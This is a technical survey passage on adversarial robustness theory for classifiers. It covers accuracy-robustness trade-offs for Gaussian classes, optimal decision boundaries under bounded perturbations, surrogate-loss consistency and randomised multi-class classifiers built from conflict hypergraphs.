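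The better rule depends on how often attacks happen. With a limit of 0.3, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an error rate 5 percentage points higher than the Bayes classifier's on unaltered inputs and 8.3 points lower on attacked ones. It makes fewer errors overall only if the attacker alters more than about 38% of inputs.

### When the trade-off disappears

The trade-off arises because the attacker's set and the spread of the data have different shapes. When the shapes match, inputs can move furthest in the directions where they vary most. Bhagoji and colleagues show that z is then a multiple of μ, and α* = ‖μ‖ − ε. The attack shortens the mean without changing its direction, so the Bayes classifier remains the best rule for every ε up to ‖μ‖.

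In the example, this happens if the attacker's move is limited by its total length. An attacker who can move each of the 26 coordinates by 0.3 can move an input a distance of up to 0.3 · √26 = 1.53. An attacker who can move it that far in any direction is stronger, and the lowest possible error rises from 11.5% to 27.7%. The Bayes classifier achieves this minimum, so the designer can get the best protection without losing any accuracy on unaltered data. A weaker attack can therefore create a trade-off that a stronger one doesn't.

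The trade-off also disappears if all entries of μ are equal and each coordinate has the same attack limit and variance, because the attacker then erases the same share of each entry. The one-dimensional case of two bell curves meets these conditions, and its cut-off at 0 remains optimal until the attacker can move both means to 0. Dohmatob gives this case as an example in which the Bayes classifier is not optimal under attack. With equally frequent classes, that is true only if the attack limit is greater than half the distance between the means, because always giving the same answer then does better.

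Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that non-robust features, the coordinates that are useful on ordinary data but useless under attack, arise because people limit the attacker without regard to the geometry of the data. This is exactly right for normally distributed classes with the same covariance. If the classes have different spreads, the best boundary can move under attack even in one dimension.

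### Learning the rule from examples

A designer who has to estimate μ from examples needs more of them to withstand an attack than to classify unaltered inputs. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for normally distributed classes and an attacker who can change each coordinate by a limited amount. Bhagoji and colleagues later worked out the lowest possible error for any number of examples.

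In their model each entry of μ is itself a draw from N(0, 1/m), and every coordinate has variance 1 within a class. The designer knows m and sees n labelled examples. Reversing the sign of the class 0 examples gives n draws with mean μ, and the best estimate of μ is their sum divided by m + n. The best rule is then the solution of the convex program with this estimate in place of μ. (The published proof leaves out the remaining uncertainty about μ, which adds 1/(m + n) to the variance of each coordinate. This makes little difference when m is large.)

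Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, m is 50 and the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.1. The entries of μ are typically about 0.14 in size, and after one example the designer's estimates of them are typically about 0.02. Together, these estimates are enough to classify unaltered inputs with an error of about 2.5%. But the attacker can erase practically all of them, so no rule based on one example does noticeably better than a coin toss under attack. With 10 examples the lowest error under attack is about 18%, and with 20 it is about 2.3%. The designer therefore needs about 20 times as much data to do as well under attack as on unaltered inputs.

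Schmidt and colleagues let m grow in proportion to √d. They found that the number of examples needed under attack lies between a constant times ε²d/log d and another constant times ε²d. On unaltered data, a fixed number of examples is enough in this setting, however large d is. To get the lower bound, they count only the cases in which the attacker can make the two estimated classes coincide. Bhagoji and colleagues also count the errors that occur when the classes overlap but remain distinguishable, which removes the gap between the bounds.

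### Perturbed training data and accuracy on subgroups

Adversarial training can also change which features a classifier uses on unaltered inputs. Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026) study this in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* for linear rules on normal data with two features. The core feature always follows the label, while the spurious feature follows it only for a share ζ of the training data. A standard example is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier can do well on this set by using the background, but it then fails on the less common combinations.

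Suppose the class means are 1 standard deviation from zero on the core feature and 2 on the spurious one, and ζ is 95%. According to the paper's formulas, the best linear rule for the training data classifies 98% of typical inputs correctly but only 28% of atypical ones. Its accuracy is 94.6% on data like the training set and 63% on a test set where the two groups are the same size.

Wang and colleagues fit a rule to the original data, perturb the data to harm that rule as much as possible, fit a second rule to the perturbed data, and compare both on unperturbed, balanced test data. Earlier work by Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to increase reliance on spurious features. Wang and colleagues find the same when the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature and ζ is high. But when the perturbation is limited per coordinate, the second rule can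 be more accurate than the first on balanced data. This happens over a wide range of feature strengths if ζ is moderate, and also at high ζ if the core feature is easier to separate. Perturbations limited in total length bring no consistent gain.

The example with 26 coordinates suggests why the type of limit matters. Moving every coordinate by the same amount removes a larger share of a weak feature than of a strong one, so the second rule relies less on the weaker feature. If the weaker feature is the spurious one, balanced accuracy improves.

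The calculations use a perturbation of only 0.01, with class means between 0.5 and 3, so they show the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size in practice. In simulations on synthetic two-dimensional data, the pattern was the same when the perturbations were recomputed at every training step. Wang and colleagues did not test for this pattern on real images, where the strength of a feature is hard to measure.

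### Does high dimension make vulnerability unavoidable?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Dohmatob (2019) argued that any classifier that makes some errors on ordinary inputs must be vulnerable in high dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues studied points on two concentric spheres, and Dohmatob studied a broader family of distributions. Both arguments use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, almost all the mass lies close to any region with non-negligible probability. If a classifier misclassifies the inputs in such a region, almost every input has an error nearby.

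If a class is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction and the classifier misclassifies a share Q(t) of it, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, then at least a share Q(t − r/σ) of the class lies within distance r of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. With an error rate of 1%, t is 2.33, so at least half of the class lies within 2.33σ of an error and at least 99% lies within 4.65σ. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input is about 100σ from the class mean, so some change of less than 5% of that distance will almost always cause an error.

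The distance of 4.65σ stays the same as the dimension d grows, but it becomes small compared with the typical distance from the mean, σ√d. Whether people would notice the attack therefore depends on whether they judge a change against the overall size of the variation in the data or against something else, such as the difference between two faces.

The argument also applies only if the classifier makes errors on unaltered data. When the classes are well separated, a classifier can make almost none. If each class mean is 10σ from the boundary, the error rate is below 10⁻²², and an attacker has to move a typical input by about 10σ, in any number of dimensions. The argument also depends on how each class is spread out. Photographs of faces, for example, may lie close to a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images, in which case the inequality for normal classes doesn't apply directly.

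Adding coordinates can't raise the lowest possible adversarial risk if the attacker's reach in the existing ones stays the same, because the designer can ignore the new ones. The new coordinates can harm only a classifier that uses them badly.

Dohmatob later derived a bound that holds for every classifier, including those that make no ordinary errors. If both classes concentrate around their centres, the lowest possible error approaches one half as the budget grows. But the bound applies only when the budget is at least the distance between the centres. Two normal classes with the same covariance are already indistinguishable when the budget is half that distance, so the bound doesn't cover small perturbations. In Dohmatob's example, with normal classes and a limit on the perturbation of each coordinate, the bound gets weaker as the number of coordinates rises.

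In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) also prove an upper bound on the robustness of every classifier, assuming that a smooth function generates the data from hidden variables. They highlight the smoothness of that function and the number of hidden variables, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

### Faces and digits with a known best classifier

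A neural network trained on photographs may be vulnerable because every accurate classifier is vulnerable on those photographs, or because training missed a better one. Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real photographs, so experiments on them can't easily separate the two explanations. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by generating images from known distributions.

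They started with celebrity photographs from CelebA, which have labels such as "smiling", and handwritten digits from MNIST. They fitted a mixture of many normal distributions to the images of each class. Each component varies mainly along a few directions, 10 for faces and 6 for digits, with a little noise in all the others. Images drawn from these mixtures look somewhat blurred but realistic, and the likelihood ratio is easy to compute for any image. This gave 12 face datasets and 3 digit datasets for which the Bayes classifier is known, and its accuracy was close to 100% on all of them.

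Richardson and Weiss prove that the Bayes classifier is robust if all components have the same small noise and vary equally along their main directions. Each component then lies close to a flat, low-dimensional surface, and the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest surface. Moving an image by some distance changes its distance to any surface by at most that amount, so an image on a surface of its own class keeps its label until it has moved at least half the distance to the nearest surface of the other class. This argument holds for any number of pixels. But if one class is much more spread out than the other in some direction, a tiny step away from the narrow class can change the prediction.

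They set the noise to 0.01 in every component of the symmetric datasets. In the asymmetric ones, they added a broad component with noise of 0.5 to each class. They then measured the average distance an attack had to move an image to change a correct prediction. For male and female faces, this distance for the Bayes classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric dataset and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. Altered faces were almost indistinguishable from the originals at average distances below 1.5, and clearly different at around 3.

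On the symmetric datasets, they also trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of image classifier at the time, and two support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. One SVM was linear, and the other used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares an image with training examples and allows a curved boundary.

| Symmetric dataset | Bayes classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
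| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The numbers are the average distances needed to change a correct prediction. The CNN was at least 98% accurate on unaltered images in all 15 datasets, but small changes to the images caused errors in every one. Making the network wider or deeper didn't help. Neither did increasing the training set to a million images, so the shortage of training examples that Schmidt and colleagues describe probably doesn't explain the errors. Adversarial training with TRADES, a leading method at the time, produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was much less accurate.

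These results show that high dimension alone does not make vulnerability unavoidable. They are consistent with the isoperimetric inequality because the Bayes classifier makes almost no errors on these datasets, which leaves almost no misclassified images for an unaltered image to be close to.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) offers a simple model of how training can miss the robust rule. Suppose only k of d coordinates vary in the data and the rest are always zero. The weights that a linear rule gives to the constant coordinates have no effect on unaltered inputs, so gradient descent never changes them from their random starting values. An attacker can exploit all these leftover weights together by moving the constant coordinates, and the change needed to cause an error shrinks like 1/√(d − k). High dimension causes vulnerability in this model only because training leaves the useless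 weights in place. Something similar may happen in the CNNs, since the successful attacks of Richardson and Weiss move images off the surfaces on which the training data lie.

The RBF SVM shows that training on the same data can produce a much more robust classifier, though a slightly less accurate one. It averaged 95% accuracy on the 12 face datasets, compared with almost 100% for the CNN, although it made no errors on the digits. The measured distances may also be too large for the more robust classifiers, since a gradient-based attack can miss a smaller perturbation that causes an error.

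The RBF SVM was also harder to fool than the CNN on real images, both on five CelebA tasks and on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, its accuracy was on average 7% lower than the CNN's. CNNs trained on the symmetric synthetic faces were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real faces than CNNs trained on real ones, which suggests that the synthetic data imitate real faces reasonably well. But Richardson and Weiss imposed the equal noise that makes the Bayes classifier robust, and real photographs may not have it. Some of the vulnerability of networks trained on real photographs could therefore still be unavoidable.

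## Overlapping classes on a line: how the best boundary moves

If two normal classes on a line have the same spread, an attack doesn't move the best boundary until the attacker can merge the classes completely. If their spreads differ, the attack does move the boundary, and the shift can be larger than the distance the attacker can move an input.

Take a threshold rule that predicts 1 from t upwards. The attacker can push an input across t only if the input starts within ε of t, and inputs that start on the wrong side are errors anyway. The rule therefore fails on class 0 from t − ε upwards and on class 1 up to t + ε:

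adversarial risk = ½ · [p0(x ≥ t − ε) + p1(x ≤ t + ε)]

Raising t by a small amount h puts the class 0 inputs just above t − ε out of the attacker's reach, which lowers the risk by ½ · h · p0(t − ε). It also brings the class 1 inputs just above t + ε within reach, which adds ½ · h · p1(t + ε). At the best cut-off the two effects cancel:

p1(t + ε) = p0(t − ε)

When ε is 0, this condition means that the likelihood ratio at t is 1. Under attack, it equates the two classes' densities at points 2ε apart. Where the prediction switches from 1 to 0 instead, the condition is p0(t + ε) = p1(t − ε). If the classes aren't equally frequent, each density is multiplied by the frequency of its class.

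The condition also holds at cut-offs where the risk is at a peak. Requiring the slope p1′(t + ε) to be at least p0′(t − ε) excludes those. Earlier work had justified the condition only for small enough ε. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that it holds for every ε when the densities are continuous. The proof uses the fact that, on a line, some optimal classifier always has boundaries more than 2ε apart, so the strips around them don't overlap and each boundary has its own equation.

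### Equal means and unequal spreads

Let class 0 follow N(0, 1) and class 1 follow N(0, 4), so that class 1 has twice the standard deviation. The two densities cross at −1.36 and 1.36. The Bayes classifier predicts 0 between these points and 1 outside them, with an error rate of 33.9%.

Now let ε be 0.5. At the cut-off 1.36, the condition compares p0(0.86), which is 0.276, with p1(1.86), which is 0.129. Moving the cut-off outwards therefore saves about twice as much of class 0 as it gives up of class 1. For a rule that predicts 0 when |x| is below b, the condition reduces to a quadratic equation, and the best b is

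b = (5ε + √(16ε² + 24 log 2)) / 3

With ε = 0.5 this gives 2.35. The rule errs on 45.5% of attacked inputs, while the Bayes classifier errs on 51.9%, which is worse than always guessing the same class. The rule achieves its lower error by sacrificing most of its accuracy on class 1. Under attack, it correctly classifies about 94% of class 0 but only 15% of class 1.

| ε | Best cut-off b | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the cut-off 1.36 | Error of the best cut-off on unaltered inputs |
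| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.36 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 36.9% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 40.8% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 45.5% | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 3.57 | 49.4% | 74.1% | 46.3% |

The choice between the two rules hardly matters when the budget is small. The error rate is flat near its minimum, so misplacing a cut-off by a small distance increases the error in proportion to the square of that distance. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the extra error on unaltered inputs grows about sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The lowest adversarial risk never quite reaches 50%, because far enough from 0, class 1 remains more common even after the attack.

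### Could a rule of another shape do better?

So far the comparison covers only rules with a symmetric pair of cut-offs. Frank's procedure for checking all the others is to find every point that passes the density and slope tests, form every rule whose boundaries are such points and lie more than 2ε apart, and compare the risks. For ε = 0.5, the equation for a switch from 0 to 1 has the solutions 2.35 and −0.68, and the slope test rejects −0.68. By symmetry, a switch from 1 to 0 can happen only at −2.35. That leaves five rules. Always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 each have a risk of 50%. Predicting 1 only above 2.35 or only below −2.35 gives 47.8%, and predicting 1 in both regions gives 45.5%.

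Pydi and Jog prove the same thing from the attacker's side, by constructing a coupling that pairs as much mass as possible within 2ε, here a distance of 1. With the numbers of this example, it works as follows:

- Between −0.23 and 0.23, class 1 has the lower density, and all of its mass there pairs with class 0 mass at the same point.
- On each side, class 1 mass between 0.23 and 2.85 from the centre pairs with class 0 mass between 0.23 and 1.85 from the centre. The pairing runs in order from the inside out, and no two partners are more than 1 apart.
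- Class 0 mass more than 1.85 from the centre pairs with class 1 mass exactly 1 further out.

Together these pairs contain 91.0% of each class. The other 9.0% of class 1 lies more than 2.85 from the centre and must pair with the remaining class 0 mass near 0. So no classifier can have an adversarial risk below ½ · (1 − 0.090) = 45.5%, and the cut-off at 2.35 achieves this minimum.

Finding the coupling is the hard part. Pairing all the mass in order from left to right, which here means pairing each class 0 input x with 2x, gives a bound of only 34.1%, because 31.7% of the mass then has a partner more than 1 away. Pydi and Jog's construction also works for normal classes that differ in both mean and spread, where the two cut-offs lie at different distances from the centre.

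They solve two more families. If each class is uniform on an interval, the best rule predicts the narrower class on its own interval enlarged by ε on both sides. Let class 0 be uniform from −1 to 1 and class 1 from −4 to 4, with ε = 0.5. The best rule predicts 0 from −1.5 to 1.5. It never fails on class 0, fails on the half of class 1 that lies within 2 of the centre, and has an adversarial risk of 25%. Boundaries left at −1 and 1 would give 43.8%. (The published theorem omits the factor of one half in this risk.)

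For triangular densities, the attack can remove a boundary. Suppose class 0 has a triangular density from −1 to 1 and class 1 a wider one from −2 to 4, each with its peak in the middle. For ε below 0.5, the best rule predicts 0 on an interval and 1 on both sides of it. On the left, class 1 extends only 1 unit beyond class 0. Once 2ε reaches that distance, predicting 1 there no longer reduces the error under attack, so only the right-hand boundary remains. Frank proves a similar general result. If the data fill a single interval and no input's label is certain, the number of separate stretches on which the best rule predicts either class never increases as ε grows.

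### When several classifiers are best

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the probability of class 1 is ¼ up to 0 and ¾ above it. The Bayes classifier has its cut-off at 0 and an error rate of 25%. Frank uses this example to show that the optimal classifier may no longer be unique under attack. With ε = 0.2, any cut-off t from −0.2 to 0.2 satisfies the boundary condition, because p1(t + ε) and p0(t − ε) are both ¾. Moving the cut-off within this range trades errors on one class for equally many on the other, so the adversarial risk stays at 40%.

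These rules differ on unaltered inputs, where the cut-off at 0 still has an error rate of 25%, while those at −0.2 and 0.2 have 30%. A designer who considers only adversarial risk could choose any of them, and so could lose 5 percentage points of accuracy without gaining any protection.

Another of Frank's examples allows a different kind of freedom, because the predictions on part of the line don't affect the adversarial risk. Class 0 makes up 10% of the inputs and is spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, and class 1 fills the rest of the range from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.15, always predicting 1 is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 10%. Predicting 0 between −0.1 and 0.1 gives the same risk, because the attacker can push every class 0 input out of this stretch but can't push any class 1 input into it. Any other predictions there, even wildly alternating ones, would also give the same risk.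 On unaltered inputs, however, predicting 0 in this stretch lowers the error rate from 10% to 6%. (The paper states a larger difference, which doesn't follow from its densities.)

Frank's notion of uniqueness allows the second kind of freedom but not the first. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every classifier that matches both wherever they agree is also optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense. It is unique in the example with 10% of class 0, but not in the example with the step at 0. There, the cut-offs at −0.2 and 0.2 disagree only between those points, but a rule that predicts 1 from −0.2 to 0 and above 0.2 has an adversarial risk of 55%, because it creates extra boundaries for the attacker to exploit.

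When the classes have densities, there are two other ways to recognise uniqueness. One is that all optimal classifiers have the same error rate on class 0 under attack. The step example fails this condition because the rate ranges from 25% to 55%. The other is that, for some optimal attack, the moved classes are equally probable only on a set of zero mass. The step example fails this too, because every optimal attack creates a region where the classes are equally likely, even though one class is three times as likely as the other at every input before the attack.

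How often uniqueness fails depends on the distribution:

- For normal classes with equal means and different spreads, such as N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the best classifier is unique for every ε.
- For equally frequent normal classes with the same spread, it is unique until ε reaches half the distance between the means. From then on, always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 are both optimal.
- In an example with straight-line densities in which class 1 is twice as common as class 0, uniqueness fails at a single budget, about 0.22, where a cut-off and the rule "always 1" have the same risk.

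Frank observes that with unequal class frequencies uniqueness often fails for only a few values of ε, but leaves the reason open.

### How far the boundary can move

In most of Frank's examples, the boundary under attack stays within ε of the Bayes boundary. Frank proves this on a line, under mild conditions, when the overall input distribution is uniform on an interval or when the input determines the label. If the two classifiers also have the same number M of intervals and no density exceeds K, the extra error on unaltered inputs is at most 4εMK. The exception is the example of normal classes with different spreads, where the boundary moves by 0.99, almost 2ε, when ε = 0.5. For very large ε, the cut-off is close to 3ε.

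In more dimensions the shape of the boundary also matters. Suppose the rule predicts 1 inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions and 0 outside it. Enlarging the ball slightly adds a shell of endangered class 0 inputs at radius R + ε and rescues a shell of class 1 inputs at radius R − ε. The outer shell has the larger area, so the boundary condition becomes

(R − ε)^(d−1) · p1(at R − ε) = (R + ε)^(d−1) · p0(at R + ε)

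With R = 5, ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, class 1 has to be 43% denser at the inner shell than class 0 is at the outer one. Attacks therefore tend to shrink a region that bulges outwards.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound the displacement in any dimension d. They measure it by the largest distance from a point in either classifier's class 1 region to the other's class 1 region, within a bounded part of the space. This distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary may have corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks as ε falls when d is large. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10, the three expressions are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.68, before multiplying by the constants. The theorem requires the difference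 between the two densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

In the proof, Morris and colleagues take the point of the attacked classifier's class 1 region that lies furthest outside the Bayes region, at a distance D. They remove a ball around this point and compare the effects on the risk. The gain is proportional to D, because class 0 outweighs class 1 there by at least that much. The loss comes from the larger outer shell and is proportional to ε divided by the ball's radius. Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, so the removal would lower the risk if D were much larger than ε. At a corner, the ball may have to be as small as D, which makes the loss proportional to ε/D, so the removal lowers the risk only if D is much larger than √ε. Removing a ball cannot lower an optimal classifier's risk, which gives the two bounds. Worked examples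 in the paper suggest that neither rate can be improved.

Morris and colleagues allow a classifier of any shape, and their bounds are informative only when ε is small compared with the features of the data. Their results therefore need not conflict with the problems constructed by Tsipras and colleagues and by Nakkiran, in which no linear rule is both accurate and robust. Morris and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but the sample size it requires grows roughly like ε^(−2d) for smooth boundaries. With ten coordinates and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁰ examples, so the guarantee has little practical value except in very low dimensions.

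### What training on a surrogate loss can miss

Uniqueness also determines whether the usual way of training can find the best classifier. Training fits a score f(x) by minimising a surrogate loss φ instead of the error rate, and the classifier predicts 1 where the score is positive. The loss is φ(f(x)) for an input of class 1 and φ(−f(x)) for an input of class 0. One common choice is the hinge loss, φ(s) = max(0, 1 − s). In adversarial training, the loss for each input is the highest one that the attacker can cause by moving the input by at most ε.

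A surrogate loss is consistent if pushing it towards its lowest value always pushes the error rate towards its lowest value too. On unaltered data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at score 0, so the hinge and logistic losses are both consistent. Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for all distributions when the data is under attack.

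Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a simple counterexample. Both classes are uniform on the interval from −ε to ε, so the best a classifier can do is guess, with an error rate of 50%. The score is 1/n everywhere except at 0, where it is −1/n. The attacker can move every class 1 input to 0, where the rule predicts 0, and every class 0 input away from 0, where the rule predicts 1. The adversarial risk is therefore 100% for every n. The hinge loss under attack is 1 + 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. No score can achieve a hinge loss below 1, because with identical classes the average loss of a score s is ½ · [φ(s) + φ(−s)], which for a convex loss φ is at least φ(0), and φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss.

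The loss fails here because a score of 0 minimises its average when both classes are equally likely, and scores very close to 0 can have any pattern of signs. Frank and Niles-Weed had already shown that a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when some nonzero score has a lower average loss than 0 in this equally likely case. No convex loss has this property. The ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1, does have it, since its average is 1 at a score of 0 and ½ at a score of 1 or −1. However, non-convex losses are harder to minimise.

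Identical classes are an unusual case, and for many distributions a convex loss is safe. Frank proved in a companion paper that, if the classes have densities, a convex loss that is consistent on ordinary data is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For N(0, 1) against N(0, 4), adversarial training with the hinge loss can therefore find the cut-off at 2.35, given enough data and a flexible enough score. In the step example it may fail for any positive ε. With ε = 0.2, the score with the lowest hinge loss under attack is 0 from −0.2 to 0.2. A score that is very slightly positive on the left half of this interval and very slightly negative on the right has almost the same loss, but an adversarial risk of 55% instead of 40%.

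The theorem proves that such bad scores exist but does not show that training will find them. A network that learns smooth functions may well avoid a score that changes sign at a single point. Still, a low surrogate loss does not guarantee a low adversarial risk in these cases.

Consistency also doesn't determine how low the loss must get to ensure a low error rate. On unaltered data, this depends on how clear-cut the labels are. With the logistic loss, if one class has a probability of at least 75% at every input, the excess error rate is at most 7.6 times the excess loss. If the minimum is only 60%, the factor is about 50, and at 50% there is no finite factor. Frank extends bounds of this type to attacks, where they depend on the probabilities under an optimal attack. The 75% in the step example therefore doesn't help, because the attack reduces it to 50% on part of the line.

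Frank proves that for losses that are consistent under attack for every distribution, such as the ramp loss, the excess adversarial risk is at most a fixed multiple of the excess loss, and the multiple is the same for all distributions. No single bound can cover all distributions for convex losses, but if a convex loss is consistent for a particular distribution, it has a bound that depends on that distribution. Nobody yet knows whether these bounds are the best possible.

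### Which label should count after the move?

All these results use the convention that an altered input keeps its original label. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala and colleagues object that this can count a correct answer as an error. They show digits and small photographs, taken from work by Sharif and colleagues, in which a limited change to the pixels alters what a person sees, and they argue that a classifier that changes its answer along with the person has not made a mistake.

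Their definition therefore uses a base classifier, such as human vision, as the reference. An alteration counts as adversarial only if the classifier agreed with the base classifier before the move, and the move changes the classifier's answer but not the base classifier's. Suggala and colleagues prove that if the base classifier is a Bayes classifier, minimising the ordinary error rate plus any multiple of this new risk always yields a Bayes classifier. A rule that copies the base classifier everywhere can't disagree with it after a move, so its new risk is zero, and its ordinary error is already as low as possible. There is therefore no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this case.

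The definition that scores a classifier against the true label at the new position, which Gourdeau and colleagues call "exact-in-the-ball" risk, doesn't require the base classifier's answer to stay the same. Applied to N(0, 1) against N(0, 4) with ε = 0.5, and with the Bayes classifier as the reference, the definitions rank the two cut-offs in opposite orders:

| What counts as an error | Cut-off 1.36 | Cut-off 2.35 |
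| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong about the original label after an attack | 51.9% | 45.5% |
| Differs from the Bayes classifier at some point within reach | 0% | 44.9% |
| Meets all the conditions of Suggala and colleagues | 0% | 5.0% |

The zeros show the objection's main weakness when classes overlap. In this example an input's position doesn't determine its label, and the Bayes classifier is wrong about a third of unaltered inputs. A class 1 input that an attacker moves from 1.5 to 1.2 still belongs to class 1. If class 1 is spam, a reworded message is still spam. A designer who keeps the cut-off at 1.36 because its adversarial risk is "zero" will misjudge more than half of the attacked messages. The objection is much stronger when the label describes what the altered input shows, as when one digit has been changed into another.

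Pydi and Jog report a similar distinction, drawn by Gourdeau and colleagues, in which the original-label definition measures how sensitive the output is to corrupted inputs, while the other measures how well a classifier matches the truth even on corrupted inputs. Both definitions give the same best classifiers if almost no input lies within ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary. Suggala and colleagues prove that, under this condition, combining ordinary error with the original-label risk also leads to a Bayes classifier. In the example with unequal spreads, 32% of inputs lie within ε of a boundary.

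Their own result also depends on the base classifier being a Bayes classifier. If the people who supply the reference labels make systematic mistakes, the two goals conflict again, and giving robustness more weight makes the trained classifier reproduce more of those mistakes.

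## Three classes in mutual conflict: when the best classifier must randomise

With two classes, a designer who may use any classifier gains nothing by randomising its output, but with three classes randomising can help. Suppose the data consist of three equally likely inputs, one from each class, at the corners u, v and w of a triangle with sides of length 2. With ε = 1.1, the attacker can move any two of them to their midpoint, which is 1 away from each, but can't move all three to the same point, because even the centre of the triangle is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 from each corner.

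A deterministic classifier gives only one answer at the midpoint between u and v, so it can't be safely right about both. The same goes for the other two pairs. It is therefore safe on at most one corner, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. Always predicting the class of u achieves exactly 2/3.

A randomised classifier can do better. When an input could have come from either of two corners, the classifier picks one of their two classes with equal probability. Otherwise, it predicts the class of the nearest corner. No point is within reach of all three corners, so the right class always has a probability of at least 1/2, and the adversarial risk is 1/2. The classifier still labels every unaltered input correctly, because the attacker can't reach any corner from another.

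| Budget ε | Inputs the attacker can bring together | Lowest risk, deterministic | Lowest risk, randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 1.155 | Any two | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| From 1.155 | All three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

### The conflict hypergraph and its linear program

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute the lowest risk for any finite dataset and any number of classes. The computation starts from a conflict hypergraph, which has a vertex for each data point. Its hyperedges, which can join more than two points, are the sets of points from different classes that the attacker can move to a common place. In the triangle, the three pairs of corners are hyperedges at ε = 1.1, and the set of all three corners becomes a hyperedge too when ε reaches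 1.155.

Let p_v be the probability of the data point v, and let q_v be the probability that the classifier is right about v after the most harmful move. The points of a hyperedge e can all end up at the same place, where the classifier's probabilities for the different classes add up to 1. Their values of q therefore add up to at most 1, and

1 − lowest adversarial risk = the largest value of Σ p_v · q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the points of each hyperedge

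This is a linear program that standard software can solve, and its solution also describes a classifier. At a place x, the classifier assigns each class a probability equal to the largest q_v among that class's points that could have moved to x. The points with these largest values come from different classes and can all reach x, so they form a hyperedge, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. Any remaining probability can go to any class.

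For the triangle with ε = 1.1, the constraints are q_u + q_v ≤ 1, q_u + q_w ≤ 1 and q_v + q_w ≤ 1. Adding them gives q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 3/2, so the classifier is right at most half the time, and setting every q to ½ achieves this. For a deterministic classifier, every q is 0 or 1, so at most one can be 1. Once ε is large enough for all three corners to be perturbed to the same point, the extra constraint q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1 applies, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time.

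If the classes aren't equally frequent and conflicts occur only between pairs, the highest possible accuracy under attack is the largest of ½ and the class frequencies p_u, p_v and p_w. With frequencies of 40%, 30% and 30%, randomising therefore raises the accuracy from 40% to 50%. It doesn't help with frequencies of 60%, 20% and 20%, because always predicting the most common class is already right 60% of the time. If all three corners can meet, the highest possible accuracy is the largest class frequency. (Dai and colleagues print these values as losses, but they are accuracies.)

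The number of possible hyperedges grows quickly. Three classes of 1,000 points each give about a billion sets of points to check, so Dai and colleagues also solve the program without the hyperedges that have more than m points. Dropping constraints can only raise the computed accuracy, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error. This bound is the exact answer for an easier game, in which the attacker must give the classifier a list of m classes that includes the true one. For the triangle with ε = 1.2 and m = 2, the bound is 1/2, while the true value is 2/3.

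### The attacker's half of the program

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. In this dual, the attacker gives each hyperedge e a weight z_e so that, for every point v, the weights of the hyperedges containing v add up to at least p_v. The attacker minimises the total weight.

To turn the weights into an attack, the attacker picks a common location for each hyperedge e and sends at most z_e of the mass of each point in e there. The classifier can then correctly classify at most z_e of the mass that arrives through e, so its accuracy can't exceed the total weight.

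In the triangle with ε = 1.1, each pair gets a weight of 1/6. The attacker moves each input to one of the two neighbouring midpoints, chosen by a fair coin toss. Each midpoint then holds equal amounts of two classes, so the Bayes error of the moved distributions is 1/2. The best randomised classifier has the same adversarial risk.

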